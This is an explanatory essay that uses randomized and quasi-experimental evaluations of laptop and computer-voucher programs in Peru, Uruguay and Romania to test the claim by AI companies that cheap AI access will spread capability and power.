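# What computer giveaway programs show about the promise that cheap AI will spread capability and power

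## The promise of cheap access and how to test it

A computer giveaway program supplies people with a laptop, a phone, an internet connection or a voucher toward one of these, free or well below cost. Governments, charities and researchers have run such programs since the early 2000s, mostly for schoolchildren and poor households, expecting that people who get the tools will learn more, earn more or take a larger part in public life. Economists have evaluated many of these programs with methods that separate their effects from other influences. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and governments began to make a similar promise about artificial intelligence, that ability and power will spread once everyone has it cheaply or free. The older programs offer the longest record of whether such promises come true.

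### One Laptop per Child

The best-known giveaway began in January 2005 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced a laptop that would cost $100. His nonprofit, One Laptop per Child (OLPC), would sell the machine to governments, whose education ministries would give one to every child. In a lecture later that year, published by the Carnegie Council, Negroponte described OLPC as "an education project; not a laptop project". He also spoke of making as many as 200 million machines in the second year, at a time when the world produced just under 50 million laptops a year.

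The theory came from Seymour Papert, Negroponte's long-time colleague at MIT. Morgan Ames, who wrote a book about OLPC, recalls in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019) that Negroponte used to call the project Papert's life's work. Papert held that children learn by constructing ideas for themselves, that they need a computer to do it well, and that having several pupils share one computer makes as little sense as having them share one pencil. Negroponte argued that small children learn to walk and talk by trying things out, but at six they enter school and spend twelve years being told things. He thought a laptop would let them keep learning by trying things out. MIT News' *Annan presents prototype $100 laptop at World Summit on Information Society* quotes him as saying that the best education may come from "independent interaction and exploration" and not from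 the classroom. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, endorsed the idea at the same event. His speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at media event for "One Laptop Per Child"* (2005), promised that the machines would cost their recipients nothing and that children would learn by doing and from one another.

Teachers had a small part in OLPC's plan. *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?* (Warschauer and Ames, 2010) reports that OLPC rejected curriculum reform as too slow or expensive, and saw limited value in teacher training where many teachers were absent or had little schooling themselves. Papert expected children to learn to use the laptop on their own and then teach each other, as millions of adult computer buyers had done.

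Negroponte's evidence came mostly from earlier projects. In the lecture, he said that children in Senegal had taken to donated Apple computers as readily as children in the suburbs of Boston, and that truancy in Maine had dropped almost to zero in the grades where the state had given pupils laptops since 2002. None of these accounts included a comparison group. Maine was also an awkward precedent because, as Warschauer and Ames point out, school laptop programs like it mostly came with technical support, teacher training and a planned rollout, all of which OLPC proposed to do without.

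Negroponte did not think the gap in the evidence mattered. He argued that nobody would ask for a pilot project and a control group before bringing electricity to a village, and that laptops were no different. He was assuming that a laptop does for a child's learning what a power line does for a house, which is what a trial would test. Skipping pilots also had practical consequences. The first model's keyboard membrane was so thin that keys came off in normal use, and a third of the technical problems Uruguay reported involved replacing the keyboard.

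The laptops also cost more than planned. Negroponte had reckoned on $20 per child per year, a $100 machine spread over five years, and compared this with school spending of about $200 per child in even the poorest country. Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma (2009), in *One Laptop Per Child*, give a list price of $199, before deployment, teacher training and maintenance, and Warschauer and Ames put the bulk price at about $188. Warschauer and Ames also cite an estimate of about $75 per pupil per year for a full program, while Rwanda was spending about $109 per pupil on all of primary education. OLPC at first took orders only in lots of a million. By August 2010 it had delivered or taken orders for about 1.5 million laptops, more than 80% of them for countries that the World Bank classes as upper-middle or high income. Cheap computers did arrive, but largely from established manufacturers, which OLPC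 had prompted to build small, inexpensive "netbooks". Kraemer and colleagues report that 10 million netbooks were sold in 2008 alone.

Birmingham, Alabama, came close to a pure test of the theory. The mayor pressed the school district to give a laptop to every child in the first five grades, reasoning that adults should then "get out of their way". Teachers could have two hours of paid training. The city did not pay for repairs or for internet access in elementary classrooms. Within twenty months, according to the studies that Warschauer and Ames draw on, many of the laptops were broken or unusable, schools made little use of the rest, and use at home brought little benefit. The city council then cut the funding.

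Children can teach themselves some computer skills. At about the same time, the Indian researcher Sugata Mitra's Hole in the Wall project put computers in walls and playground kiosks for children to use unsupervised. In the World Bank's *Two visions for EdTech*, Frank Van Cappelle of UNICEF and Cristóbal Cobo report that the children quickly picked up digital skills from one another. But boys usually dominated the kiosks, and in one location the other users shut out Dalit children, who belong to a historically marginalized caste.

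### The same promise for AI

In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revived the comparison with electricity. Announcing an agreement to offer the citizens of Malta a year of its paid service, it said it was "turning intelligence into a global utility", available like electricity to anyone, anywhere, in whatever amount they need. OpenAI (2026) added that this vision matters only if people can use the tools to improve their lives, a condition that OLPC's founders had mostly dismissed. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, foresaw a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter". As with electricity, people would then have access but rely on a supplier for it.

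In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They too begin with electricity, describing its arrival in a rural American town in the 1920s, and they concede that many of its benefits reached people unevenly. They say access matters because they expect a broad distribution of power to make societies more resilient and free.

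Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made the most sweeping version of the claim. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement from July 2025, he promised to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", meaning an AI beyond human ability that works for each person's goals. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer essay from August 2026, adds a political argument that if everyone has superintelligence, people and institutions with competing interests will check one another, and nobody will dominate. Free versions would reach billions of people.

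Governments have used similar but more cautious language. The European Union and ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the signatories stress affordable access and connectivity and take note of a non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

### Four meanings of "democratizing"

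*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratising". The first is wider use, where more people can operate AI tools because the tools are cheap, simple or free. The second is wider development, where more people can build or alter AI systems, for example with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing permission. The third is sharing AI's benefits, or more narrowly its profits. Taxes and a basic income could spread the money that AI earns, or firms could bind themselves in advance to give away part of any enormous windfall. The fourth is shared governance, which gives the people AI affects a say in decisions about it, through means such as legislation or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

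Broad access and public control can conflict, because a public with a real say might vote to restrict access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which few people outside pharmaceutical research need and which someone could repurpose to find new toxins. A small number of licensed users could run it, and everyone could still have the medicines. For this reason, Seger and colleagues put governance first and suggest that anyone who means only "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

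Many speakers do not say which sense they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the language processing and machine learning papers that take democratization as a theme state no goal for it, and 59% do not explain how it would come about. Altman (2026) is clearer than most, writing in *Our principles* that everyone should have access and that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not rest with the laboratories alone. Wider use and shared governance are separate promises, and a company could keep one and break the other. Nearly all giveaway programs aim at wider use, so their results bear on the other three senses only to the extent that wider use leads to them.

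### Access, capability and power

The promise of cheap AI conflates access, capability and power, but wider use can increase one without increasing the others. Access is having the tool. Capability is what a person can actually get done. Power is the ability to get one's way when interests conflict, and it depends on how capable a person is relative to others.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. A tenant fighting an eviction has access to AI legal help once the app is on her phone. She has capability if the app helps her file a defense that the court accepts. To do that, she must recognize the deadline, hold the right papers and notice when the advice does not fit her case. Whether she has gained any power over her landlord depends on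 what he has gained meanwhile. If the app only brings her up to the standard of the lawyer he was already paying, she has gained a good deal. If he runs the same model for a thousand times as long on the same case, she may have gained none. Such a difference is possible under the plan in Zuckerberg's essay, because people who want more computing power than Meta's free version provides would buy it at auction.

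Test scores and earnings surveys measure capability, or something near it. Power is harder to observe, and most studies can at best measure political behavior, such as voting or protest, or a person's position relative to other people. So even when a program succeeds by the usual measures, we may not know whether it gave anyone more power. But a program that adds no capability is unlikely to add power, so the measurements of capability come first.

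### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose a ministry gives out laptops and test scores go up. They might have gone up anyway, or the ministry might have started with its most energetic schools. Three research designs address these problems.

In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered the tool, so the groups start out alike on average and researchers can attribute later differences to the offer. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) used this design in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, which studied 531 rural schools that had been randomly assigned to receive OLPC laptops or not.

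A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below an eligibility cutoff. Suppose families below a certain income get a computer voucher. Families just under the cutoff are otherwise nearly alike to those just over it, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the voucher's effect, though only for families with incomes near it.

Researchers using difference-in-differences compare the change in a group that had a program with the change in a group that didn't. If scores rise by 4 points in districts with the program and by 3 points in districts without it, the estimated effect is 1 point. The method works only if scores in both sets of districts would have changed by the same amount without the program, which nobody can observe directly.

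The effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Counting the non-users keeps the comparison fair, because people who choose to use a tool differ from people who don't. Governments also need this number, since they can only make the offer. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores in a group, and it lets researchers compare results from different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD lifts a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile, and a gain of 0.06 SD lifts the same pupil to about the 52nd.

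### Why a tool that works can show almost no effect

The effect of the offer is an average over people in very different situations, and it helps to take it apart:

average effect = take-up × share of users who use the tool productively × effect on a productive user

The first term, take-up, is the share of people offered the tool who start to use it. The second is the share of those users who do something with it that serves the outcome being studied, such as practicing arithmetic if the outcome is an arithmetic test. The third is how much people gain when they use the tool this way. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama's amplification thesis, that technology enlarges abilities and intentions people already have, is mostly a claim about the second term.

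In a hypothetical program, 80% of the pupils offered a laptop use it. A quarter of those users study with it, and each of them gains 0.3 SD, which would be a very good result for most school programs. The average effect across all pupils offered a laptop is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD. Many evaluations would report this as no effect, even though one pupil in five got the benefit the laptop's makers promised.

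An effect of this size is also hard to detect. A trial that randomly assigns individuals to two equal groups needs roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD. For 0.06 SD it needs about 8,700, because detecting an effect one fifth as large takes twenty-five times as many people. A trial that randomly assigns whole schools needs even more. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against an average effect in this range. Large trials can rule out smaller effects. Cueto and colleagues ruled out gains above 0.05 SD on Peru's second-grade exams, which would exclude even the modest average in the example.

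The formula assumes that users who do nothing productive with the tool neither gain nor lose. If they played games in time they would otherwise have spent on homework, and lost 0.1 SD each, they would pull the average down by 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.06 SD and cancel the gain exactly. The formula also assumes that nobody in the comparison group gets the tool. In Peru, the government later sent some laptops to the comparison schools, and in trials of AI the comparison group can often open a free chatbot on a phone. The measured effect then depends on the difference in take-up between the groups. If 40% of the comparison group in the invented program had found a laptop and used it just as well, the measured effect would fall to 0.03 SD.

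Trial results may also fail to hold at scale, because part of what people with the tool gain may come at the expense of those without it. A job-seeker who uses AI to polish an application may beat applicants who wrote their own, but giving all of them the AI would not create more jobs. Wider access would not erase gains in reading or arithmetic in this way, but it would erase gains in rank, and power is more like rank than like a skill.

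An average gain can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half the pupils in the invented program attend strong schools and half attend weak ones, and take-up is the same in both. Suppose also that 40% of users in the strong schools study with the laptop, compared with 10% in the weak ones. The average gain is still 0.06 SD, but pupils in the strong schools gain 0.096 SD and those in the weak schools gain 0.024 SD. Giving everyone the same free laptop has therefore widened the gap between the two groups by 0.072 SD, more than the average gain.

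## Peru and Uruguay: a laptop for every pupil

Peru bought about 900,000 laptops from One Laptop per Child, more than any other country, and Uruguay came second with about 585,000. Peru sent laptops without internet access to schools in its poorest districts, while Uruguay gave a connected laptop to every pupil in its public primary schools. The evidence from Peru is much stronger because chance decided which of several hundred schools there would get a laptop for every child.

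### Ten years of laptops in rural Peru

The Peruvian government began in 2008 by sending 40,000 laptops to about 500 schools. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports that the government at first favored schools with both electricity and internet access. Few of the remaining schools in the poorest districts had a connection, so it dropped the internet condition. Each laptop, known as an XO, came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, puzzles, tools for making music, three programming environments and parts of Wikipedia. Children could add little to these, because they had no internet connection and the XO did not run Windows software.

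The government paid about $200 for each laptop. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) puts public spending per primary pupil at about $461 in 2009 (in 2015 dollars), so one laptop cost roughly two-fifths of what the state spent on a pupil in a year. Even if the cost were spread over five years, as Negroponte had proposed, the laptop alone would take up almost 9% of annual spending per pupil.

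Many of the schools lacked more basic things. Of the 531 schools in the long-term trial, about half had no piped water and only about a fifth had a library. All were multigrade schools, where one teacher takes several grades at once, and they had about 60 pupils on average.

The researchers grouped 956 public rural schools by region, size and share of overage pupils, then drew lots within each group. They later left out 105 one-teacher schools because the government decided to give laptops to all of those. They also left out 320 schools in a shorter trial because the government had promised laptops to that trial's comparison schools once it ended in 2011. This left 296 schools in the program and 235 comparison schools.

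By the end of 2009, the program schools had about one XO per pupil. The comparison schools had almost none until 2011, when the government began sending them some, and by 2019 they had about 0.4 per pupil. From 2013 on, comparison schools were about as likely as program schools to own at least one XO, so the trial's later years compare a laptop for every child with a few laptops to share. If most of the benefit came from the first few machines in a school, this comparison would miss it. But Cueto and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the earlier years and for older pupils, where the gap in access was wider.

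Second graders in the program schools did no better on the national exams held each year from 2009 to 2016. Their scores averaged 0.04 SD lower in mathematics and 0.06 SD lower in reading, differences that could easily be due to chance. With 95% confidence, the researchers could rule out gains larger than 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. The results showed no clear trend over the eight years.

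The second graders who took this exam had used laptops at school for at most about two years, so their results help show whether schools became better at teaching with laptops, but reveal little about how a child fares after a whole primary education with one. To study the longer-term effects, the researchers traced pupils through later exams and school records. They found no significant gains in fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth grade. In eighth grade, pupils from program schools scored 0.03 SD higher in mathematics and 0.01 SD lower in reading, which is practically no difference.

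The exam data are incomplete. Only schools with at least five second graders were supposed to take part in the exam, and the share of the trial's schools that took part fell from 71% in 2012 to about 39% in 2016. But program and comparison schools took part at similar rates, and leaving out the years with the lowest coverage hardly changes the result.

The only apparent effect on schooling was a small drop in the share of pupils who moved up to the next grade. In an average year, that share was 86.9% in comparison schools and 1.0 percentage point lower in program schools, with the drop mainly in third and fourth grade. The finding is not firm, because it is barely significant at the 10% level once the researchers allow for the number of outcomes they tested, according to their VoxDev article *One Laptop Per Child*. Peruvian teachers decide who moves up, so a small fall in promotions without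 a fall in exam scores might reflect how teachers judged their pupils' work more than what the pupils knew.

The 2024 working paper reported that fewer pupils from program schools finished primary and secondary school on time, while the journal version, *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects on completing either level. The estimated fall in on-time primary completion barely changed, from 2.2 percentage points in the working paper to 2.1 in the researchers' 2026 summary of the published study. The published wording is better, because even in 2024 the result was not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. About 96% of pupils in comparison schools eventually finished primary school, and the program made almost no difference to that figure.

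The laptops also did not bring more pupils to university. Among the oldest pupils, only 6% of the comparison group enrolled on time, and the estimate for the program group was about 1 percentage point lower. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate makes a gain of more than about half a point unlikely.

### How teachers and pupils used the laptops

In late 2013, four years into the program, the researchers surveyed and tested teachers and older pupils in 140 of the schools. Pupils in program schools gained mostly in skill with the XO itself, scoring 0.4 SD higher on a test of using it. Their advantage on ordinary computers was 0.17 SD, at the edge of statistical significance, and they had no clear advantage on a test of internet skills. They also showed no significant gain on an index of cognitive skills, which combined tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency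 and processing speed.

The teachers gained even less. The ministry expected them to take a 40-hour course on using the XO and teaching with it. About 63% of teachers in program schools said they had received some training, compared with 28% in comparison schools. But they did not score significantly higher than teachers in comparison schools on tests of using the XO, an ordinary computer and the internet.

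Teachers in program schools reported using computers in class for about 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in comparison schools, a difference that was not statistically significant. In mathematics lessons, the difference was about 15 minutes a week. The comparison teachers already used computers for 3.7 hours a week, although their schools had only about one XO laptop for every four pupils, plus a few desktops. Each child in those schools presumably got less computer time, but four times as many laptops per pupil led to only slightly more lessons with computers. If teachers' plans mostly determine how much computers are used in class, then the shortage of machines was not the main obstacle for these schools, and OLPC's insistence on one machine per child cost a great deal for little extra teaching with computers.

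The program also affected richer and poorer pupils differently. It raised the share who had used a computer at school for entertainment in the previous week by 14 percentage points overall, but by 23 points among the poorer half of pupils and 8 points among the better-off half. Entertainment included drawing and listening to music as well as games and videos. Academic use also rose more among the poorer half, by 16 points compared with 6, although that difference could be due to chance. The poorer pupils seem to have used the laptops more for everything, and they gained more skill with ordinary computers, 0.30 SD compared with 0.08 SD. Neither half gained significantly in mathematics or reading.

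The possible harms were larger for pupils whose caregivers had not finished primary school. Their rate of on-time primary completion was 3.9 percentage points lower in program schools, and 1.4 points lower for other pupils. In the one cohort with the necessary data, pupils with less-educated caregivers also scored about 0.5 standard deviations lower in fourth-grade reading. But the pattern reversed in eighth grade, so these results are too inconsistent to show that laptops widened the gap. The trial also gave no sign that laptops narrowed the gap, except in computer skills.

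The shorter trial, by Cristia and colleagues, compared 209 program schools with 110 others after about 15 months, when the program schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the previous week, 82% of pupils in program schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in comparison schools. The effect on the average of mathematics and language scores was 0.003 SD, and the trial could rule out gains larger than 0.11 SD. Low take-up cannot explain this result, because most children used the laptops.

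The researchers also copied the usage logs stored on the laptops. Almost half the pupils had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and an average session lasted about 40 minutes. Standard applications such as the word processor and the browser made up about 45% of the programs they opened, games 18% and music 14%. Programming, which Papert had promoted for children through much of his career, made up only 5%. None of the software was closely tied to the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which application to use for which lesson.

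The e-books are an example of access that did not lead to use. Only 26% of pupils in the comparison schools had more than five books at home, so a laptop with 200 books multiplied the number of books most children could read. Yet the program did not measurably change how much they read. On average, pupils said they had read three books on the laptop since receiving it. Homework time and school attendance did not change either.

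Many laptops also stayed at school, although national policy let children take them home. Among parents whose children did not regularly bring the laptop home, 42% said the school forbade it and 27% preferred to leave it at school for fear of damage or theft. Some parents believed they would have to pay if it broke. These fears were mostly exaggerated. Only 0.3% of the laptops were stolen, and about half of the 13% that broke down were repaired.

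Cristia and colleagues did find a hint of a wider benefit. On three tests of cognitive skills, pupils in program schools scored between 0.09 and 0.13 SD higher, about as much as a child normally gains in five months. The average gain fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. In the published version, *Technology and child development* (2017), Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. The 2013 survey, in different schools, found a gain of 0.14 SD, which was also not statistically significant. Two similar estimates from separate schools make a small gain in reasoning or fluency plausible, but any such gain did not carry over into exam results.

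### Laptops and internet at home

The rural trials may have failed because the laptops rarely left school, or because they had no internet connection. Two related experiments in Lima, the capital, tested these explanations. The researchers held public lotteries in classrooms at low-achieving primary schools and gave the winners an XO to keep at home. *One laptop per child at home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) covers about 1,000 of these laptops. The winners scored about 0.8 SD higher on a test of using the XO. Neither their achievement in school nor their scores on a test of abstract reasoning improved, and their teachers reported that they put less effort into schoolwork. Some of their new computer use at home replaced use elsewhere.

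*Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers then offered free high-speed home internet to 354 children who had won laptops in third to fifth grade. They also offered training sessions and a manual with links to educational sites such as Khan Academy. They could then compare children offered both a laptop and the internet with those offered only a laptop and those offered neither.

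About five months later, children offered the internet scored 0.3 SD higher on a test of internet skills than either of the other groups. Those offered laptops, with or without the internet, also improved on a test using Windows computers, so in Lima some of their skills did transfer to other machines. But mathematics and reading scores did not improve significantly. The researchers could rule out that the laptop and internet together raised scores by more than 0.08 SD in mathematics or 0.13 SD in reading, relative to children who received nothing. School grades and cognitive skills did not improve either.

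One reason is that the offer shifted where children used the internet more than it increased their total use. Children offered a connection were 22 percentage points more likely than children with only a laptop to have gone online at home in the previous week, but 8 points less likely to have used an internet café. The share who had been online anywhere was only 6 points higher. Lima already had internet cafés, so the free connection partly replaced access that children could already buy.

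The logs also showed that the children used the laptops and the internet more for entertainment than for learning, despite the training and the manuals. Some evidence suggests that they spent less time watching television and doing homework. The five-month trial may have been too short for better search skills to improve their schoolwork. Still, home access to laptops and an internet connection did not produce learning gains, just as the rural laptops had not.

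### Slow gains from internet in schools

Internet connections at school led to a different result. Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone (2021), in *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning*, studied about 23,300 Peruvian public primary schools and the second-grade exam scores of about 2.3 million pupils between 2007 and 2016. Many of the schools went online through Plan Huascarán, a national program that gave schools computers and internet access. The researchers compared classes in the same school before and after it went online. They used schools that were connected at other times, or not at all, to estimate how scores were changing in general. This design, called an event study, extends difference-in-differences to a program that reaches different schools in different years.

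In the first year after a school went online, scores were 0.028 SD higher in mathematics and 0.018 SD higher in reading. Few trials could detect effects this small. Five years after the connection, the gains had reached 0.111 SD in mathematics and 0.063 SD in reading. The comparison covers only second-grade classes, so the gains grew because later groups of seven- and eight-year-olds did better than earlier ones, not because the same children had used the internet for longer. This suggests that their schools had become better at using the internet. The published version, *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, 2023), notes that the short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions.

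By the fifth year after going online, schools were also 30% more likely than before to have a teacher with formal computer training. Scores rose as schools hired these teachers, which fits the idea that the connection became useful as schools gained staff who knew how to use it. That would also explain why the rural laptops did so little, since the teachers there took courses but showed no measurable gain in skill. The timing does not prove this, however, because pupils' own internet use rose too, and teachers may have found better materials online without any new colleagues.

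The order in which schools went online was also not random. To qualify for Plan Huascarán, a school needed electricity and a computer lab protected against theft, and larger schools had priority. Comparing each school with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between schools. The researchers also found no sign that scores had already been rising faster in schools about to be connected, and their results held when they accounted for changes in textbooks, buildings, teachers and computers. But an unmeasured change, such as a new principal who pressed for the connection and also ran the school better, could still explain part of the gain.

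The laptop trial does not necessarily contradict these findings. Cueto and colleagues suggest that the internet may add something that laptops alone do not, or that the difference lies in the schools or the methods. The trial also measured late gains less precisely than the average over eight years, which is what the limits of 0.05 SD and 0.03 SD apply to. For 2015 and 2016 alone, the mathematics estimates were 0.08 SD and -0.09 SD, each with a margin of error of more than 0.2 SD either way. Neither estimate rules out a gain as large as the 0.11 SD that followed five years of school internet. Still, the trial found no average benefit from laptops over eight years and no sign of the steady rise that followed school internet.

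Even the larger internet effect, 0.11 standard deviations, is modest. It moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That gain is valuable if it reaches every child in a country, but it took five years and a change in whom schools hired.

### Uruguay's universal program

Uruguay came closer than any other country to OLPC's original plan. Its program, Plan Ceibal, began in 2007 and reached public primary schools throughout the country by the end of 2009. Pupils and teachers each got a laptop, children could take theirs home, and the government connected schools to the internet. If Peru's program did badly because it was offline or many schools kept the laptops locked up, Uruguay's should have done better.

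Giving every pupil a laptop makes the program harder to evaluate, because once every public school has laptops, no similar school without them remains for comparison. Researchers have had to compare earlier recipients with later ones, or recipients with children who were too old to receive laptops or families the program had not yet reached. In each comparison, they can mistake some other difference between the groups for an effect of the laptops.

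The early results on test scores conflicted. Cristia and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ferrando and colleagues of 27 schools in Plan Ceibal, which found gains in both mathematics and language. In *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, De Melo, Machado and Miranda (2014) used the national rollout to follow pupils' scores over time and compare children who had had laptops for longer with those who had received them more recently. They found no effect on mathematics or reading in the first two years, and suggested this was because classes used the laptops mainly to look up information on the internet.

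The larger study deserves more weight, but its design has limits. The government sent laptops to the provinces before Montevideo, the capital, so children who had laptops for longer also lived in different places. Following the same pupils removes fixed differences between them, but not differences in how fast their regions were improving. The study also compares longer use with shorter use, so if children gained something within weeks and little after that, both groups would have gained it and the study would show no effect. Two years is also too short to detect slow improvement like the one that followed school internet in Peru.

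María Lucía Yanguas studied longer-term effects in *Technology and Educational Choices* (2020) by comparing age groups with different amounts of childhood exposure to the program. According to the summary by Cueto and colleagues, Yanguas found no effects on high school enrollment, high school graduation or entry into higher education. There was some evidence that exposed students who reached university were less likely to study science and technology and more likely to study the social sciences. That shift would be surprising if early contact with computers mainly produced engineers. The rural trial in Peru cannot test this finding because so few of its pupils went to university.

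Comparing age groups risks a different error from comparing regions. Younger Uruguayans had more exposure to laptops, but they also grew up in a different economy and chose their degrees in a different job market. If social science became more attractive for reasons unrelated to Plan Ceibal, and more so where children had had more exposure, that change would look like an effect of the laptops. The lack of any rise in graduation is easier to accept because it agrees with the Peruvian trial, but a national decline in graduation from some other cause could have hidden a small benefit. However, in a separate study that Cueto and colleagues also cite, Yanguas found that access to computers and the internet in Argentina improved promotion and graduation in secondary school.

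A laptop that goes home might also help the adults there, for example by making it easier to look for work. In *The Effect of Access to Information and Communication Technology on Household Labor Income*, Marandino and Wunnava (2017) used difference-in-differences to compare households that Plan Ceibal had reached with households it had not. They found no significant effect on average labor income, but a positive effect among households below the median. If this is right, it is the best evidence from these countries that a giveaway can raise the economic position of the poor relative to others, which is closer to a gain in power than a higher test score is.

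The income result is also easy to doubt. In those years Uruguay was raising its minimum wage and strengthening collective wage bargaining, and both matter most for low-paid workers. If the households with laptops included more of these workers, or lived in regions where the policies had more effect, their incomes could have risen faster for that reason alone. Testing different parts of the income distribution after finding no average effect also makes a chance result more likely. Evidence that adults in poorer households had used the laptops to find better-paid work would make the finding more convincing.

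Costa Rica ran a much smaller program. *Learn to Play and Play to Learn* (Meza-Cordero, 2017) compared pupils in schools that received laptops with pupils in schools that did not, surveying both groups before and after the laptops arrived. Children with laptops used computers considerably more and spent less time on homework and outdoor activities. The study provides little evidence about learning, because the schools were not chosen at random and the follow-up was short. But its findings on how children spent their time resemble those from Lima, where children with home internet may also have cut back on homework. Time spent on homework did not change in rural Peru, where most laptops stayed at school and so did not compete with study and other activities at home.

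## Romania: computer vouchers for poor families

Romania gave poor families money toward an ordinary home computer through what Romanians call the Euro 200 program. Parliament created the program in *Lege nr. 269 din 16 iunie 2004* (Parlamentul României, 2004) to spread computer skills. The law offers each low-income family with a child at school or university one 200-euro voucher and forbids the family to sell the computer for three years.

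In some years there was not enough money for all applicants, which created an income cutoff that researchers could use in a regression discontinuity design. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) used the 2008 round to study how the computers affected children. *Targeted Government Spending and Political Preferences* (Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches, 2012) used the 2005 round to study how the vouchers affected support for the politicians who gave them out.

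### How the income cutoff works

In 2008 a family could apply if it earned less than 150 lei (about $65) a month per family member. The education ministry ranked the 52,212 eligible applicants from the poorest up and awarded vouchers in that order until its budget ran out, after 35,484 vouchers. That put the cutoff at 62.58 lei (about $27) per family member, so a family of four got a voucher if its monthly income was 250 lei but not if it was 251.

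Very few families are as close to the cutoff as these two, so researchers also use families further away, whose incomes and circumstances differ more. They fit a line on each side of the cutoff showing how an outcome such as children's grades changes with income, then extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them. Including a wider range of incomes adds data but makes the comparison less fair, so a result is more convincing if it holds for both wide and narrow ranges.

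The comparison would fail if families who badly wanted a computer could understate their income by just enough to qualify. But they could not have known the cutoff in advance, because it depended on the budget and on who else applied. They also had little reason to try, since 96% of applicants had received a voucher in 2006 and all of them had in 2007. Malamud and Pop-Eleches found no unusual cluster of families just below the cutoff. Of the ten family characteristics they checked, only the child's sex differed noticeably between families on either side of it.

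The result may not hold for the very poorest applicants, who were far from the cutoff. It also measures the effect of the voucher, which differs somewhat from the effect of having a computer. About 37% of the families without a voucher had a computer anyway, and for winners who would have bought one regardless, the voucher amounted to a gift of 200 euros.

### Lower grades, better computer skills

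In the spring of 2009, about a year after the awards, Gallup interviewers reached 3,354 of the 6,418 applicant families in seven regions. Winners and losers were about equally likely to respond. Parents answered questions about roughly 5,900 children, and the interviewers questioned and tested about 4,600 children directly.

At the cutoff, winning a voucher made a family about 55 percentage points more likely to own a computer. Children in those families used a computer for 3.4 more hours a week by their own reports, or 2.4 more by their parents' reports. Of all the families, 14% had internet access, and the voucher did not change that share.

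The ministry had prepared 530 multimedia lessons and encouraged retailers to install them for free, but only 9% of households had any educational software, while 65% had games. Winning a voucher raised the share of children who played computer games every day by 14 percentage points but did not raise the share who used a computer every day for homework.

Among families with incomes within 30 lei of the cutoff, the band the researchers prefer, the voucher lowered children's grades in mathematics, Romanian and English by 0.4 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. That is about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 37th percentile. The table gives Malamud and Pop-Eleches's estimates for several income bands, based on grades the children reported themselves.

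| Effect of winning a voucher | All families | Within 30 lei | Within 15 lei | Within 7.5 lei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics grade (points) | -0.21 | -0.44 | -0.26 | -0.76 |
| Romanian grade (points) | -0.37 | -0.56 | -0.36 | -1.12 |
| English grade (points) | -0.32 | -0.63 | -0.38 | -0.78 |
| Computer test (SD) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning test (SD) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

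The evidence that grades fell is fairly strong, because all the estimates in the table are negative and so are nearly all those from the parents' reports, but the size of the fall is uncertain. It is between 0.14 and 0.25 SD when all families are included, and none of the falls is statistically significant among families within 15 lei of the income cutoff.

The program's most consistent effect was a gain in computer skills. Children in winning families did better on a twelve-question test of computer knowledge and rated themselves as more fluent at operating a computer and using applications. They did not rate themselves as better at using email or the web, which few of them had. The program therefore met the law's stated aim, which was competence with computers.

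The reasoning test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which children complete patterns of shapes. The 0.32 SD gain almost disappears among the families closest to the cutoff, though there are few of them and the estimate is imprecise. In the published version, *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (2011), Malamud and Pop-Eleches report only "some evidence" of a gain.

A ministry that simply compared children with and without a computer at home would have reached the opposite conclusion, that computers raise grades. Among families without a voucher, children with a home computer scored 0.37 points higher in mathematics than children without one. But parents who buy computers probably differ in other ways that help their children at school.

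### How one device could do both

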